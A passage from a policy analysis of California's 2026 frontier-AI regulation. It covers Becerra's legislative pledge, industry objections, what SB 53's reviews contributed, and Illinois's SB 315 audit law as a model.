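### Becerra's pledge and the opposition

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to move quickly with the Legislature, beginning in January, to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. He left out limits on self-improvement but said he would adjust his plans where the evidence required it.

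Becerra takes office on 4 January, three days after California's first reports are due. If the Department of Technology delivers on time, legislators will receive its advice just as they and Becerra begin drafting, a coincidence that helps the reviews more than any feature of SB 53 does.

A pledge is weaker than a bill, and the main negotiations have not begun. The statements Newsom's office collected in November are all favorable, and some come from groups with a stake in the result. AVERI exists to promote auditing. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and its leader, Andrew Freedman, called the report a detailed roadmap.

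Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 even though it does not force companies to use the new verifiers. They are likely to fight a bill that makes them mandatory. President Trump, who wants faster AI development because of competition with China, dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", according to Kuang.

One of the more substantial objections is that stricter rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established firms. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, makes this argument in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argues that new developers would have to pay for monitoring staff, technology and internal committees before they had much income. OpenAI similarly warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs. In August 2026 it said that its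 own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The objection is weak against new duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is much stronger against baseline standards for every AI company, and it has some force against counting investment instead of revenue, which would extend the rules to young laboratories. Legislators could partly answer it by applying the most expensive requirements only to models with dangerous capabilities. Kimura himself accepts that the protections may be necessary even if OpenAI benefits from them.

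Others doubt OpenAI's motives. Nathan Calvin, who followed the company's dealings over SB 53, called its professed support for the law "a little funny" but welcomed its request. The Next Web reports Business Insider's cynical reading, in which the company advertises how capable its unreleased models are and then takes credit for slowing them down. The proposal could still be good even if it is self-interested. But OpenAI asked for much less than the November report proposes, so its support for an amendment in August does not mean it will support Becerra's bill.

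Xavier Becerra's campaign promised a process that "includes industry input but is not captured by it" (*Artificial Intelligence*). SB 53's passage through the Assembly shows how hard that can be.

### What SB 53 contributed

SB 53 helped California respond in 2026, mostly through its ordinary duties. Two of the four amendments that Newsom asked about build on its text. One would have verifiers check documents that SB 53 already requires companies to produce, and the other would widen its definition of a critical safety incident. Without SB 53, the state would have had to require the documents before anyone could verify them.

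The law also made the gap in the state's rules easy to see. After an official told a public hearing that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, critics could point to particular words that needed changing. They could not have done this under a voluntary system, which would have had no threshold.

The Office of Emergency Services best supports the claim that reviews build expertise. Under SB 53, it receives incident reports and internal-risk summaries, and it spent part of the summer evaluating the thresholds. Newsom then ordered the Government Operations Agency to consult the office. He might have done so without SB 53, because the office is the state's disaster agency and runs a cybersecurity center. It is also unclear whether the confidential summaries influenced the November report.

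The office has gained at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* at the University of Oxford. Two other contributors to the study have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, so the state is competing for expertise with the companies it oversees.

SB 53's statutory reviews contributed very little that the public can see. The Department of Technology had gathered comments on the definitions by June. It belongs to the agency that wrote the November report, so its staff may have shared what they learned.

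Still, the events of 2026 count both for and against the skeptic's third premise. Newsom already wanted stronger rules, yet he ordered a report with specific proposals and a deadline. He needed a study even though he was willing to act, and SB 53's reviews were too narrow and too late to provide it.

A broader review might have helped sooner. In autumn 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened the duty to report hacking so that it applied only when someone suffered physical harm. An official required to review the incident definitions could have raised the same problem in early 2026, with months left in the session. Legislators might have ignored the advice before the July attack, but they would have had a draft amendment ready in August, when OpenAI made its request and time was short.

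2026 was also an unusual year in which to test the reviews. Hacking incidents were in the news, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and industry leaders endorsed a slowdown. A yearly report adds the least in such conditions, because people already know the subject matters. It could be more useful in a year with no scandal, when a fixed date might be the only reason for a committee to discuss AI. There hasn't been such a year yet.

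### Illinois's route to a stronger law

No review prompted Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, and probably no scandal did either. The law follows the same general approach as SB 53 but requires independent audits, a requirement California's legislators had removed. OpenAI supported the Illinois law.

Illinois legislators most likely passed SB 315 by the end of May, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill takes effect at the start of 2027, and under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed after 31 May cannot take effect before the following June unless three-fifths of each chamber votes for an earlier date.

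This suggests that stronger rules don't require an official review or a disaster. Illinois legislators had no report from SB 53's reviews to read, but they could use California's statute as a model, along with the audit requirements in SB 1047 and the early drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A public record of rejected proposals can evidently be useful to another state.

OpenAI calls this process "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. Calvin replied that it sounded like normal federalism. The process gives California another way to update SB 53. Companies that operate in both states will have to arrange audits for Illinois from 2027, so a similar requirement in California would cost them less than it would have in 2025. California legislators will also be able to see whether companies covered by the Illinois law can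 find enough auditors.
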